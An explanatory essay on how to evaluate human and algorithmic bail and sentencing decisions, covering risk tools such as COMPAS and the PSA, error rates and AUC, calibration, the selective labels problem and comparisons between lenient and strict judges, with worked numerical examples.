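# Why legal judgments by humans and machines are hard to evaluate

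## What it takes to call a legal decision right or wrong

Courts decide whom to hold in jail before trial, how long a sentence to impose and which side wins a dispute. Statistical formulas for some of these decisions date back to the 1920s, and researchers now compare both the formulas and newer machine-learning systems with human judges. Any such comparison needs a record of the right answers that does not depend on the person or machine being evaluated. Legal decisions rarely have such a record, so much of the argument over whether machines judge better than people depends on what evaluators have used instead.

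Suppose that police have arrested a man of 21 for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), and he missed a court date last year. In the United States, he will appear before a judge for a bail hearing within 24 to 48 hours (Ludwig and Mullainathan, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, 2021). The judge can release him on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand cash bail, or keep him in jail. The judge has to estimate whether he will come back for trial and whether he endangers the public, not whether he is guilty, and usually has a few minutes to do it (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, 2021). The judge has the charge and the record on file, and also sees things that aren't in the file, such as how the man behaves in the room,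 which may be informative or noise.

A bail hearing involves a prediction and a decision, and either can be wrong without the other. Two judges may both estimate a one-in-five chance that a defendant will miss court, but disagree about whether that is low enough for release. What the defendant does later can't show which judge's tolerance for risk was better. It is evidence only about the prediction, and weak evidence in any single case, since some people with a one-in-five chance of missing court will miss it even though the judge estimated their risk correctly. Evaluators therefore look at many cases together and check whether about a fifth of the people a judge rated at one in five failed to appear. That test works only for people the judge released. A defendant in jail has no chance to skip court or commit another crime in town, so later events can't reveal whether the judge jailed him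 needlessly.

### Three answer keys

Of all legal judgments, predictions of a defendant's conduct have the most definite answer to check against, because the evaluator can eventually look up whether the predicted event happened. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, uses these predictions as its main case for that reason. It contrasts them with the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award, which are both very hard to measure.

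Predicting how a court will rule is different from deciding what the law requires. Lawyers make such predictions when they tell clients the odds of winning an appeal, and the court's ruling shows whether they were right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave language models a task of this sort, detecting human rights violations. Every case that reaches judgment has a ruling to check the prediction against, but the check measures only agreement with the court. If the court got the law wrong, a model that predicted the ruling is still marked correct.

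When a judge or a machine decides a case, the only standard for checking the decision is the law, and people who know the law well disagree about it. Appeal courts often do not try to identify a single right answer. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, for which the maximum was seventeen and a half years. The trial judge in La Crosse County gave him consecutive sentences of four and seven years. The justices asked whether the judge had explained the reasoning, relied on facts in the record and applied the proper law, not whether eleven years was the correct total. A shorter or longer sentence could have passed the same test. Comparing a machine's proposed sentence with the eleven years would measure only its agreement with that trial judge.

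### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Most of the evidence on machine judgment in criminal courts concerns risk assessment tools, which are formulas or models that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is used in pretrial hearings. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions to pick the nine factors that best predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court before trial. The factors cover the defendant's age, criminal history (including past failures to appear) and whether the current offence is violent.

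*Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists the points the PSA assigns, so anyone can score the man arrested for theft. For failure to appear, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the old conviction and two for the missed court date. Those four points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, he gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, one for the misdemeanour and one for the missed date, and the seven points convert to a score of 5 out of 6. If he were two years older with the same record, he would score 4. He does not trigger the separate flag for violence. Dozens of jurisdictions use the PSA. Each has its own scheme for turning scores into a recommendation on release, and the judge receives a printout with the scores, their inputs and the recommendation, as *Triage Score* (2026) describes.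 The judge is free to depart from the recommendation.

COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, now called equivant. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group of offenders. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score of 4 means that about 30 per cent of the group look less risky and 60 per cent look more risky. The same person could score differently against a different group, and the rank alone does not give a probability of reoffending. The guide lists the inputs to the violence score (current age, age at first arrest, and scales for past violence, past noncompliance, and problems with work or schooling), but its formula uses letters in place of the numerical weights.

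COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its measures. The trial judge cited that rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision in ruling out probation. The presentence report had warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because other, independent factors supported it and the score had not been decisive.

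### Errors, rates and rankings

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants and a tool has flagged 30 of them as high risk. Within the follow-up period 20 of the 100 reoffend. Every defendant falls into one of four cells:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 14 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) |
| Flagged as low risk | 6 (false negatives) | 64 (true negatives) |

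The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among people who would not reoffend, which is 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among people who would reoffend, which is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. Each rate has a different denominator. Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of people rated high risk who would not reoffend, which here is 16 out of 30, or more than half.

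Accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is the most intuitive measure but the least helpful. The tool in the table is right 78 times in 100, while a rule that always predicts no reoffending would be right 80 times. This problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where 5 per cent of people reoffend, predicting that none will is 95 per cent accurate but misses every reoffender. Base rates can be even lower in practice. Desmarais and colleagues report that typically fewer than 1 to 3 per cent of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime.

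The table also depends on where someone draws the line for "high risk". If the court lowered the line so that the tool flagged 50 people, they might include 17 of the 20 reoffenders but also 33 of the 80 others. The false negative rate would halve to 15 per cent and the false positive rate would double to about 41 per cent. Statistics can't determine which line is better, because that depends on how many people one is prepared to jail needlessly to prevent a crime. A strict judge and a lenient one may disagree about that even if they agree on the risks.

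Researchers mostly use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare tools without choosing a cutoff score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. If two reoffenders scored 8 and 4 and two non-reoffenders scored 6 and 3, the reoffender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (8 against 6, 8 against 3, 4 against 3), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

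A risk tool can rank defendants very well and still give them the wrong probabilities. A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 10 of every 100 people given a 10 per cent risk reoffend. If a tool doubled every probability it issued, the AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of defendants, but a judge relying on the probabilities would jail far too many people. A tool that gave everyone the base rate of reoffending would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

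Risk tools can be well calibrated. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, found that 16.9 per cent of probation cases rated low risk by COMPAS ended in rearrest, compared with 32.7 per cent of medium-risk and 53.8 per cent of high-risk cases, and that these rates were close to the expected ones. But calibration is rarely reported. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies, and only two reported calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

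### How well the tools score

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six tools used before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these tools included COMPAS and the PSA, and that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 across 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Across all studies, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, and an AUC of 0.42 is worse than guessing. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs.

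Researchers describe similar AUCs with different adjectives. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues call their results "good to excellent", which fits a scale that the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* describes as common in the field, where "good" starts at 0.64 and "excellent" at 0.71. Northpointe's own guide calls 0.65 to 0.69 modest to moderate. Fazel and colleagues, who decline to use fixed cut-offs, rate the sentencing tools poor to moderate. It is safer to read the AUC in terms of pairs, each made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not. At an AUC of 0.70, the tool fails to rank the reoffender higher in three pairs out of ten. The reoffending data behind these figures are also less reliable than two decimal places suggest. In 10 of the 16 larger sentencing studies, researchers could usually search only one state's records, so a crime in another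 state could go uncounted.

### What a superhuman claim has to specify

None of these figures shows that a tool beats a person. A superhuman claim here means a claim that a machine does better than a stated group of humans on a stated measure. Such a claim is meaningless unless someone specifies the humans, the information they had, the cases and the measure.

Much of the research that directly compares people with algorithmic tools uses members of the public recruited online rather than judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. These participants read a short description of each defendant. An experienced judge may do better or worse than they do, so a tool that outperforms them won't necessarily outperform a judge. The information people receive matters just as much. The participants typically see the same tidy facts as the algorithm, and in one experiment they also learned after each answer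 whether they had been right, which judges do not. A judge at a bail hearing has more information than the algorithm, but also more distractions.

A risk assessment tool's performance also varies with the cases it is used on. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for the PSA on 22,387 felony cases in the New Mexico county. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports that the PSA's score for failure to appear did not distinguish lower-risk from higher-risk people there, while its score for new arrests did. Both scores worked better for white defendants than for Native Americans. If a tool outperforms judges in one county, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in another.

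A tool's scores yield a pair of error rates for every possible cutoff, and the AUC summarizes them all. A judge who simply releases or jails defendants yields only one pair, and may have had aims other than preventing reoffending. Judges have no natural AUC unless someone asks them to write down their predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what the defendants did was about 0.2. That is weak, but correlation and AUC are on different scales, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.2 and an AUC of 0.65 which forecaster was better.

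A claim can be fully stated and still not be testable. When a judge jails a defendant, no one can observe what that person would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Even where outcomes are known, people disagree about fairness, because a tool can treat two groups alike by one error measure and differently by another, as happened in the dispute over COMPAS and race. The human baseline is also open to dispute, since people can look better or worse depending on which participants a study uses and what information they have. Fluri and colleagues cite unseen outcomes and disagreement over fairness as reasons why past claims of superhuman legal ability remain contested. They propose checking a model's answers for contradictions instead, which requires no answer key.

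## Outcomes that are never seen because the defendant was jailed

Courts learn how defendants behave before trial only if judges release them. Statisticians describe the missing information in terms of potential outcomes, meaning what a person would do under each decision the judge could make. Let D = 1 if the judge releases the defendant and D = 0 if the judge jails them. Let Y(release) = 1 if the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released, and 0 otherwise. Every defendant has a value of Y(release), but the data contain it only where D = 1.

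*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this difficulty its name. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome. Outcomes are missing selectively because judges try to jail the risky defendants. The better a judge is at this, the less the defendants with recorded outcomes resemble those without them. If a flood destroyed a tenth of a court's files, an evaluator could still use the rest, because the loss would be unrelated to how risky the defendants were.

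Missing outcomes can also be hidden by the way a dataset records them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) defines the recorded outcome as D multiplied by Y(release). This gives every jailed defendant a 0, the same value as a released defendant who kept every court date, so jailed defendants would look the safest of all if the zeros were taken literally. Comparisons between real groups of defendants can mislead in a similar way. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2018) studied 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large American city. Of the defendants whom judges released without bail, 15 per cent missed a court date, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to post bail. The lower rate doesn't show that judges set bail for safer people,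 because those who couldn't pay might wait in jail and so have no chance to miss court, and those who did pay stood to lose their money.

### Which disagreements an evaluator can score

The record shows whether a defendant failed only if the judge released them. It can therefore be used to check an algorithm's decision to jail someone the judge released, but not its decision to release someone the judge jailed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same asymmetry while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment data showed whether the model was right to reject applicants whom loan officers had approved, but there was no such data for applicants the officers had refused, because they never received loans.

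Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them fail. An algorithm run afterwards on the same files would also release 700. The judge released 600 of the algorithm's 700, and 100 of those 600 failed. The judge jailed the remaining 100 defendants the algorithm would have released.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 600 people, 100 failures | 100 people, 40 failures |
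| Judge jailed | 100 people, failures unknown | 200 people, failures unknown |

The algorithm's total is 100 failures plus any that would have occurred among the 100 people in the bottom left cell. If none of them would have failed, its total is 100, which is 40 fewer than the judge's. If all of them would have failed, its total is 200, which is 60 more than the judge's. The totals are equal if 40 of them would have failed. The totals of 100 and 200 are worst-case bounds, which hold whatever the jailed defendants would have done, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow them.

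The 200 people whom both would jail don't affect this comparison, because the judge and the algorithm treat them alike. They do affect the false positive rate, whose denominator is everyone who would not have failed if released, including people in jail. No one sees what jailed people would have done, so no one can calculate that rate for either the judge or the algorithm.

Jailing someone needlessly is also an error. Counting these errors doesn't change the break-even point in this example, because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, so each extra failure also means one extra needless detention. But it does widen the range. If a needless detention counts as much as a failure, the algorithm could make anywhere from 80 fewer errors per 1,000 defendants than the judge to 120 more. D'Amour shows that, in general, the width of the range is the share of defendants whom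 the judge jailed and the algorithm would release, multiplied by one plus the weight of a needless detention relative to a failure. Here that is 10 per cent times two, or 200 errors per 1,000 defendants.

There is no such range if the algorithm jails everyone the judge jailed and some of the people the judge released. If it released just the 600, failures would fall from 140 to 100, but 60 more people who did not fail would be jailed. These numbers all come from the record, so the remaining argument is about whether the trade is worth making. If the algorithm instead released all 700 and another 100 from jail, there could be anywhere from 140 to 240 failures. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to use risk assessment tools to reduce the jail population, because doing so requires releasing people whom judges would have held.

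A randomised trial can avoid the problem when it compares two sets of human decisions. D'Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, considers a trial in which some decision-makers see an algorithm's advice and others do not. Suppose each group handles 1,000 randomly allocated cases and releases 700 defendants, with 140 failures in the first group and 120 in the second. Nobody knows how many of either thousand would have failed if all had been released, but random allocation makes that number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's results from the other's. The second group has 20 fewer failures and, because both groups jailed 300 people, about 20 fewer needless detentions. This calculation assumes that defendants respond to the decision and not to how the judge reached it. Even with such a trial, an evaluator can't tell exactly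 how the algorithm would have done alone, because it would release some people whom the judges jailed, and their outcomes if released are unknown.

### Guessing from released people with the same record

One way to fill the gap is to give each jailed defendant the failure rate of released defendants with the same record. Suppose that one in six released defendants with the same records as the 100 whose outcomes are unknown failed. About 17 of the 100 would then fail, bringing the algorithm's total to 117 failures, 23 fewer than the judge's. This method assumes that, among people with the same record, those in jail are no riskier or safer than those released. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability.

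Judges see things that the data leave out, so the assumption that jailed defendants would behave like released defendants with the same recorded traits may be false. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of New York bail decisions, gives a hypothetical example in which young defendants with a certain gang tattoo are very likely to reoffend and judges never release them. The dataset doesn't record tattoos, so an analyst would give every young defendant the reoffending rate of those without the tattoo, and would badly underestimate the crime that would follow if an algorithm released them all.

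Jung and colleagues work through a more extreme case, in which the judge takes both age and sex into account but the dataset records only age. Scaled to 1,000 defendants, with the judge detaining the young men, it looks like this:

| | People | Judge's decision | Would fail if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 400 | Jail | 80 |
| Young women | 100 | Release | 5 |
| Older men | 400 | Release | 40 |
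| Older women | 100 | Release | 10 |

If released, 17 per cent of the young defendants would fail, compared with 10 per cent of the older ones. But the only young defendants with recorded outcomes are the women, 5 per cent of whom fail, so an analyst who sees only age would conclude that the young are the safer group. A tool built on these data to choose 500 people for release would choose young people and predict 25 failures. There would actually be 85, compared with 50 if it had chosen older defendants.

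The direction of the error depends on how judges use their extra information. If they use it well, jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with the same record, and the simple method makes any algorithm that would release them look better than it is. If judges react to things unrelated to risk, the method gives roughly the right answer. If a judge takes nervousness as a sign of bad character, but nervous people are more likely to return to court, the method makes the algorithm look worse than it is. The evaluator can't tell which case applies without knowing how skilled the judges are, which is what the evaluation was supposed to find out.

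Ignorability is easier to believe where judges have little information beyond the file. *Triage Score* describes four Utah counties where judges made the first decision on release from documents alone, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the same documents, including the arresting officer's sworn account. Data from an ordinary bail hearing can't be that complete, because the judge also sees the defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a corresponding mathematical conclusion, that the analyst gets a range of possible results when the judge may have seen more than the data contain. A single figure requires both ignorability and some chance of release for every kind of defendant.

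### Training on the released

The same gap affects how developers build a tool. A model learns by matching records to outcomes, but outcomes are seen only for released defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem as a difference between two probabilities. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of failure given the record X, but the data give P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of failure given the record and given that a judge thought the person fit for release. In the example with young men and women, P(Y | X) for young defendants is 17 per cent and P(Y | X, D = 1) is 5 per cent.

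Better records would not completely solve this problem, because judges may never release certain kinds of defendant, which leaves no outcomes to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where a murder arrest can make a defendant ineligible for release. Standard corrections give more weight to released defendants of kinds that judges seldom release. If judges release one in four people with a given record, each person released counts four times. If they release none, there is nobody to weight, and the model's predictions for that group are extrapolated from other groups.

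They propose filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' own judgments. The developer first trains a separate model to predict the human decision, which is possible because the data record a decision for every case. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold (5 per cent in their experiments), the developer assumes that the experts are right and enters their implied prediction as the outcome. For bail, this means assuming that defendants would have failed if practically every judge would jail them. The developer then trains the final model on these cases together with the real outcomes, using weights to correct for the remaining imbalance.

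De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, and it was known only for the reports that call workers chose to investigate. Adding the workers' confident dismissals barely changed overall accuracy, probably because there were few of them. The researchers then altered the data to make a large set of uninvestigated calls harmless. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on these harmless calls, and the error showed up only when the test included them. The method can therefore help when the experts are right, but in this experiment the researchers made them right by altering the data.

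The condition is harder to defend for bail than for child protection. Every judge may jail people charged with murder because the law requires it or because one mistake would be terrible, and neither reason implies that most of those defendants would flee or kill someone if released. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. It suggests checking whether the experts' consistent decisions fall unevenly on different demographic groups, which would be a warning sign but not proof. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), on predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, takes a more direct approach. Where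 the outcome is uncertain, it uses experts' explicit guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses are at least predictions of the outcome, whereas a decision to jail someone mixes a prediction with a view about acceptable risk.

Once a court starts following a tool, the tool's scores determine which outcomes its developers see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this as a loop in which a decision-maker publishes a model, accepts the people on one side of a cutoff, and observes outcomes only for them before the next round. In bail decisions, if the tool underestimates a group's risk, the court releases them and their failures reveal the mistake, but if it overestimates their risk, the court jails them and gets no evidence that could correct the score.

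A tool trained on selective data can still be useful. A court that wants to hold the riskiest tenth of defendants needs only a correct ranking, and a ranking can be correct even if every probability is too low. Jung and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified court, where judges release everyone below a fixed level of risk and risk is equally spread out within each group of defendants. Ranking the groups by the average risk of their released members then puts them in the right order. The order can be wrong when risk varies much more in one group than in another, as with the young men and women above. Jung and colleagues also built an artificial dataset from their bail cases in which they knew what every defendant would do under either decision. They found that rankings learned from released defendants performed almost as well as the best possible ones. Such rankings can help a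 court choose whom to release at a given release rate. But the probabilities will still be too low if judges have been holding the riskier people, and a judge who relies on them will release more people than intended.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis is a middle course between assuming nothing about jailed defendants and assuming that they behave like released ones. It estimates how much the two groups would have to differ before a conclusion changed. In the example of the 1,000 defendants, the simple method put the failure rate of the 100 unknown people at one in six, and the algorithm stops beating the judge if that rate reaches 40 per cent. The odds of failure would have to more than triple, from 1:5 to 2:3. Suppose a hidden trait triples a person's odds of failing. Even if all 100 jailed defendants had it and no comparable released defendant did,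 about 38 of them would fail, and the algorithm would remain very slightly ahead. If the trait doubled the odds, about 29 would fail.

Rambachan and colleagues developed a general method of this kind. The researcher states how far the failure rates of selected and unselected people with the same record could plausibly differ, and the method returns a range for the algorithm's performance. The breakdown level is their term for the smallest allowed difference at which the conclusion no longer holds. In the bail example it is about 23 percentage points. They apply the method to personal loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score looked more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones when hidden differences between funded and unfunded applications were ignored. They report how large those differences would have to be for the disparity to vanish. People who know how the decisions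 are made can then judge whether differences of that size are realistic.

In an older approach, the researcher specifies the hidden factor in more detail: how common it is, how much it affects the judge's decision, and how much it affects failure with and without bail. The researcher tries many combinations of these values and reports the lowest and highest results. Jung and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data for which they knew the true failure rate, after concealing most of each defendant's record. They allowed the factor to double the odds of both bail and failure, and then to triple them. The ranges often missed the true failure rate, and were about as wide when little information was hidden as when a lot was.

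Their alternative method estimates the hidden factor's influence statistically, starting from loose assumptions about its size. On the artificial data, its ranges contained the true values. On the real cases, the simple method gave failure rates that were too low for policies releasing nearly everyone, as one would expect if judges had been setting bail for people who were riskier than they looked on paper. The estimates became less certain the more a policy differed from what judges had done. Even so, some policies released more than the judges' 69 per cent of defendants and had an overall failure rate below the actual 13 per cent.

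This makes it less likely that the algorithm's advantage is an illusion, but it depends on a model that nobody can fully check. Jung and colleagues assume that anything the judge sees that is missing from the data makes both bail and failure more likely, which rules out judges being misled by what they see. In their tests, they hid ordinary facts such as sex and past missed court dates, and a defendant's manner in court might affect judges quite differently.

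### When the decision changes the behaviour

The discussion so far concerns only what jailed defendants would do if released. A separate difficulty is that jail and bail conditions may change what people do later. This difficulty would remain even if an evaluator knew Y(release) for everyone, because deciding well also requires knowing what each person would do under the alternatives.

*Triage Score* divides defendants into four types according to whether they would be rearrested after release without cash bail and after a demand for cash bail. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested in either case, and "hopeless" defendants would be rearrested in both. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, and "backlash" defendants only if cash bail were demanded. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens without cash bail, so it rates hopeless and preventable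 defendants as equally dangerous, even though demanding cash bail would prevent rearrest only for the preventable ones. No one can determine a defendant's type afterwards, because each defendant receives only one of the two decisions.

The two difficulties are hard to separate in the Utah data. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release, and whose judges had not seen that recommendation, 9.8 per cent of those released without cash bail were rearrested, compared with 14.0 per cent of those required to post it. The judges may have spotted risks that the PSA missed, or cash bail, and the time in jail that can come with it, may have made people more likely to offend. The raw percentages fit both explanations, which lead to opposite conclusions about the judges.

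Conditions of release can distort a tool's training data too. Bushway and Smith (2007), cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, point out that if young offenders are riskier but judges send all of them to a programme that greatly reduces their risk, age may appear to have little connection with crime. A tool trained on those records would underestimate the risk of young defendants in a court with no such programme.

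There is evidence that detention changes later behaviour. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) used the random assignment of cases to judges to separate the effect of jail from differences between the defendants who are jailed and those who are released. Detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial. It also increased convictions, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and there were signs that it reduced formal employment. The study detected no overall effect on future crime. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, from the UNM Institute for Social Research, quotes the two opposing effects behind this result from the study's 2018 version. For defendants on the margin between jail and release, release raised the likelihood of rearrest before the case ended by 13.4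 percentage points and lowered it afterwards by 15.0 points.

In APPR's *The Benefits of Early Release from Pretrial Detention*, the researcher Matthew DeMichele goes further, reporting that the longer people stay in jail before trial, the worse they do compared with those who are released. People held for longer may have been riskier to begin with, so this comparison must also account for differences that the data don't record. But the offsetting effects in the random-assignment study are enough on their own to make the length of follow-up important. An evaluation that stops at the end of the case counts every failure that jail prevented in favor of the judge or algorithm, but leaves out any later crimes that jail helped to cause.

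## Recovering missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges

A defendant whom one judge would jail may come before another judge who releases him, and the court then learns what he does after release. Evaluators can use such differences between judges if chance decides who hears a case. Assignment is close to random in New York City, where supervising judges rotate bail judges through day and night shifts and most defendants appear shortly after arrest, so lawyers and police can rarely predict who will be on the bench. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) checked whether defendants' records were related to their judge's leniency, the share of defendants a judge releases. It found no clear relationship within the same courtroom and period, although the result was closer to statistical significance for Black defendants than for white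 ones.

When Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into fifths by leniency, the most lenient fifth released 82.9 per cent of defendants and the strictest about 61 per cent. Since both groups hear similar defendants, the lenient judges' records contain outcomes that are missing from the strict judges' records.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which shrinks a lenient judge's list of released defendants until it is as short as a stricter judge's. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear the cases of 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk and counts the riskiest ten as jailed, which leaves 80. Six of those ten had failed, so 12 failures remain.

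| | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 80 | 12 |

The evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm jails only people the lenient judge released, and the ten she jailed stay in jail.

Jailing more people reduces failures even when they are chosen at random. Jailing ten of the lenient judge's 90 at random would remove about two failures and leave 16. The strict judge has only 14, so she has some ability to pick out risky defendants, but the algorithm does better still, with 12. The evaluator can also compare how many people the algorithm would have to jail to match the strict judge's 14 failures. It would need to remove four failures, which would take about seven jailings if the six failures were spread evenly through its top ten. It could then release 83 people instead of 80. A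 gap of two failures in 100 cases could easily be luck, so a real test needs many more cases. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the New York judges into fifths, and their algorithm did better than each of the stricter groups on both comparisons.

### Separating the algorithm's skill from the lenient judge's

The total of 12 failures depends on the lenient judge's decisions as well as the algorithm's. Suppose the lenient judge noticed things that weren't in the file, and all ten people she jailed would have failed if released. Then 28 people in each hundred would fail if released. She and the algorithm together jail 16 of them, and the strict judge jails 14. But an algorithm working from the file alone might have missed several of the lenient judge's ten, and it might do no better than the strict judge if it replaced her.

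Besides random assignment, contraction therefore requires that lenient and strict judges make similar use of unobservables, the facts that judges can see but the dataset does not contain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' more exact statement, released defendants with the same predicted risk must have the same true average risk whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. The judges do not have to rank defendants in the same order.

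In the first of two tests, they trained a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict failures among people released by the other judges. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden danger, the people they released would be safer than others with the same record, and the predictions for the other judges' defendants would be too low. The predictions were about right for every group of stricter judges. That is reassuring, though two errors could have cancelled out. A strict judge who jails more people for reasons outside the file should be left with a safer released group, which could hide that judge's lack of skill.

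The second test used variation in each judge's release rate between courts and dates. If a judge released more people on some days because those people seemed safer in ways the file doesn't show, they should fail less often than their records predict. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such pattern.

Even if both assumptions hold, contraction can test only decisions to jail more people. The most lenient fifth of New York judges jailed 17.1 per cent of defendants, and contraction provides no evidence about what would happen if an algorithm released any of them. Kleinberg and colleagues compare an algorithm used this way to a driver-assist system, since it would warn a judge who is about to release someone very risky. An "auto-pilot" that also chose people to release from jail would need other evidence. Contraction can show that a strict judge could have jailed fewer people without more failures,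 but only down to the jailing rate of the most lenient judges.

### What the judges' records can establish together

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and proposes a more formal approach that treats the judge's identity as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a defendant goes free but has no other connection with how the defendant would behave. Random assignment meets part of this requirement, but the evaluator must also assume that judges influence failures only through the decision to release or jail. Arnold and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for bail judges, who make only one decision before handing the case to others. It would be less plausible for a judge who also set the terms of probation.

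Under these assumptions, each judge's record puts limits on the average risk of all defendants, including those in jail. The lenient judge in the example jailed ten people, and 18 of those released failed. If none of the ten would have failed, the average risk is 18 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 28 per cent. The strict judge's record gives a wider range of 14 to 34 per cent, so it doesn't narrow the estimate. But suppose a third judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and 21 of those released fail. The range is then 21 to 36 per cent. Because all three judges see similar defendants, the true figure must lie where the ranges overlap, between 21 and 28 per cent.

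The third judge helps because she disagrees with the lenient judge about who is dangerous. She must have released some people whom the lenient judge would have jailed, or she could not have had more than 18 failures. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) show in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* that perfect agreement is the worst case for this calculation. If every judge ranked defendants in the same order, no judge would ever release the people whom the most lenient judge jailed, and we would learn nothing about their outcomes.

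### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant, the failure rate among the people she released would be the average risk of all defendants. Arnold and colleagues call such a judge "supremely lenient". No such judge exists in their data, so they estimate her failure rate by extrapolation. For each real judge, they plot the failure rate among released defendants against the share released. They then fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent to get the estimate.

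In the example, 17.5 per cent of the strict judge's released defendants failed (14 of 80), compared with 20 per cent of the lenient judge's (18 of 90). The failure rate therefore rises by 2.5 points when the release rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If it continued in a straight line, it would reach 22.5 per cent when everyone was released, which is the estimate of average risk. This implies that four or five of the ten people the lenient judge jailed would have failed. The two judges' records alone are consistent with any number from none to all ten, so the narrower estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight.

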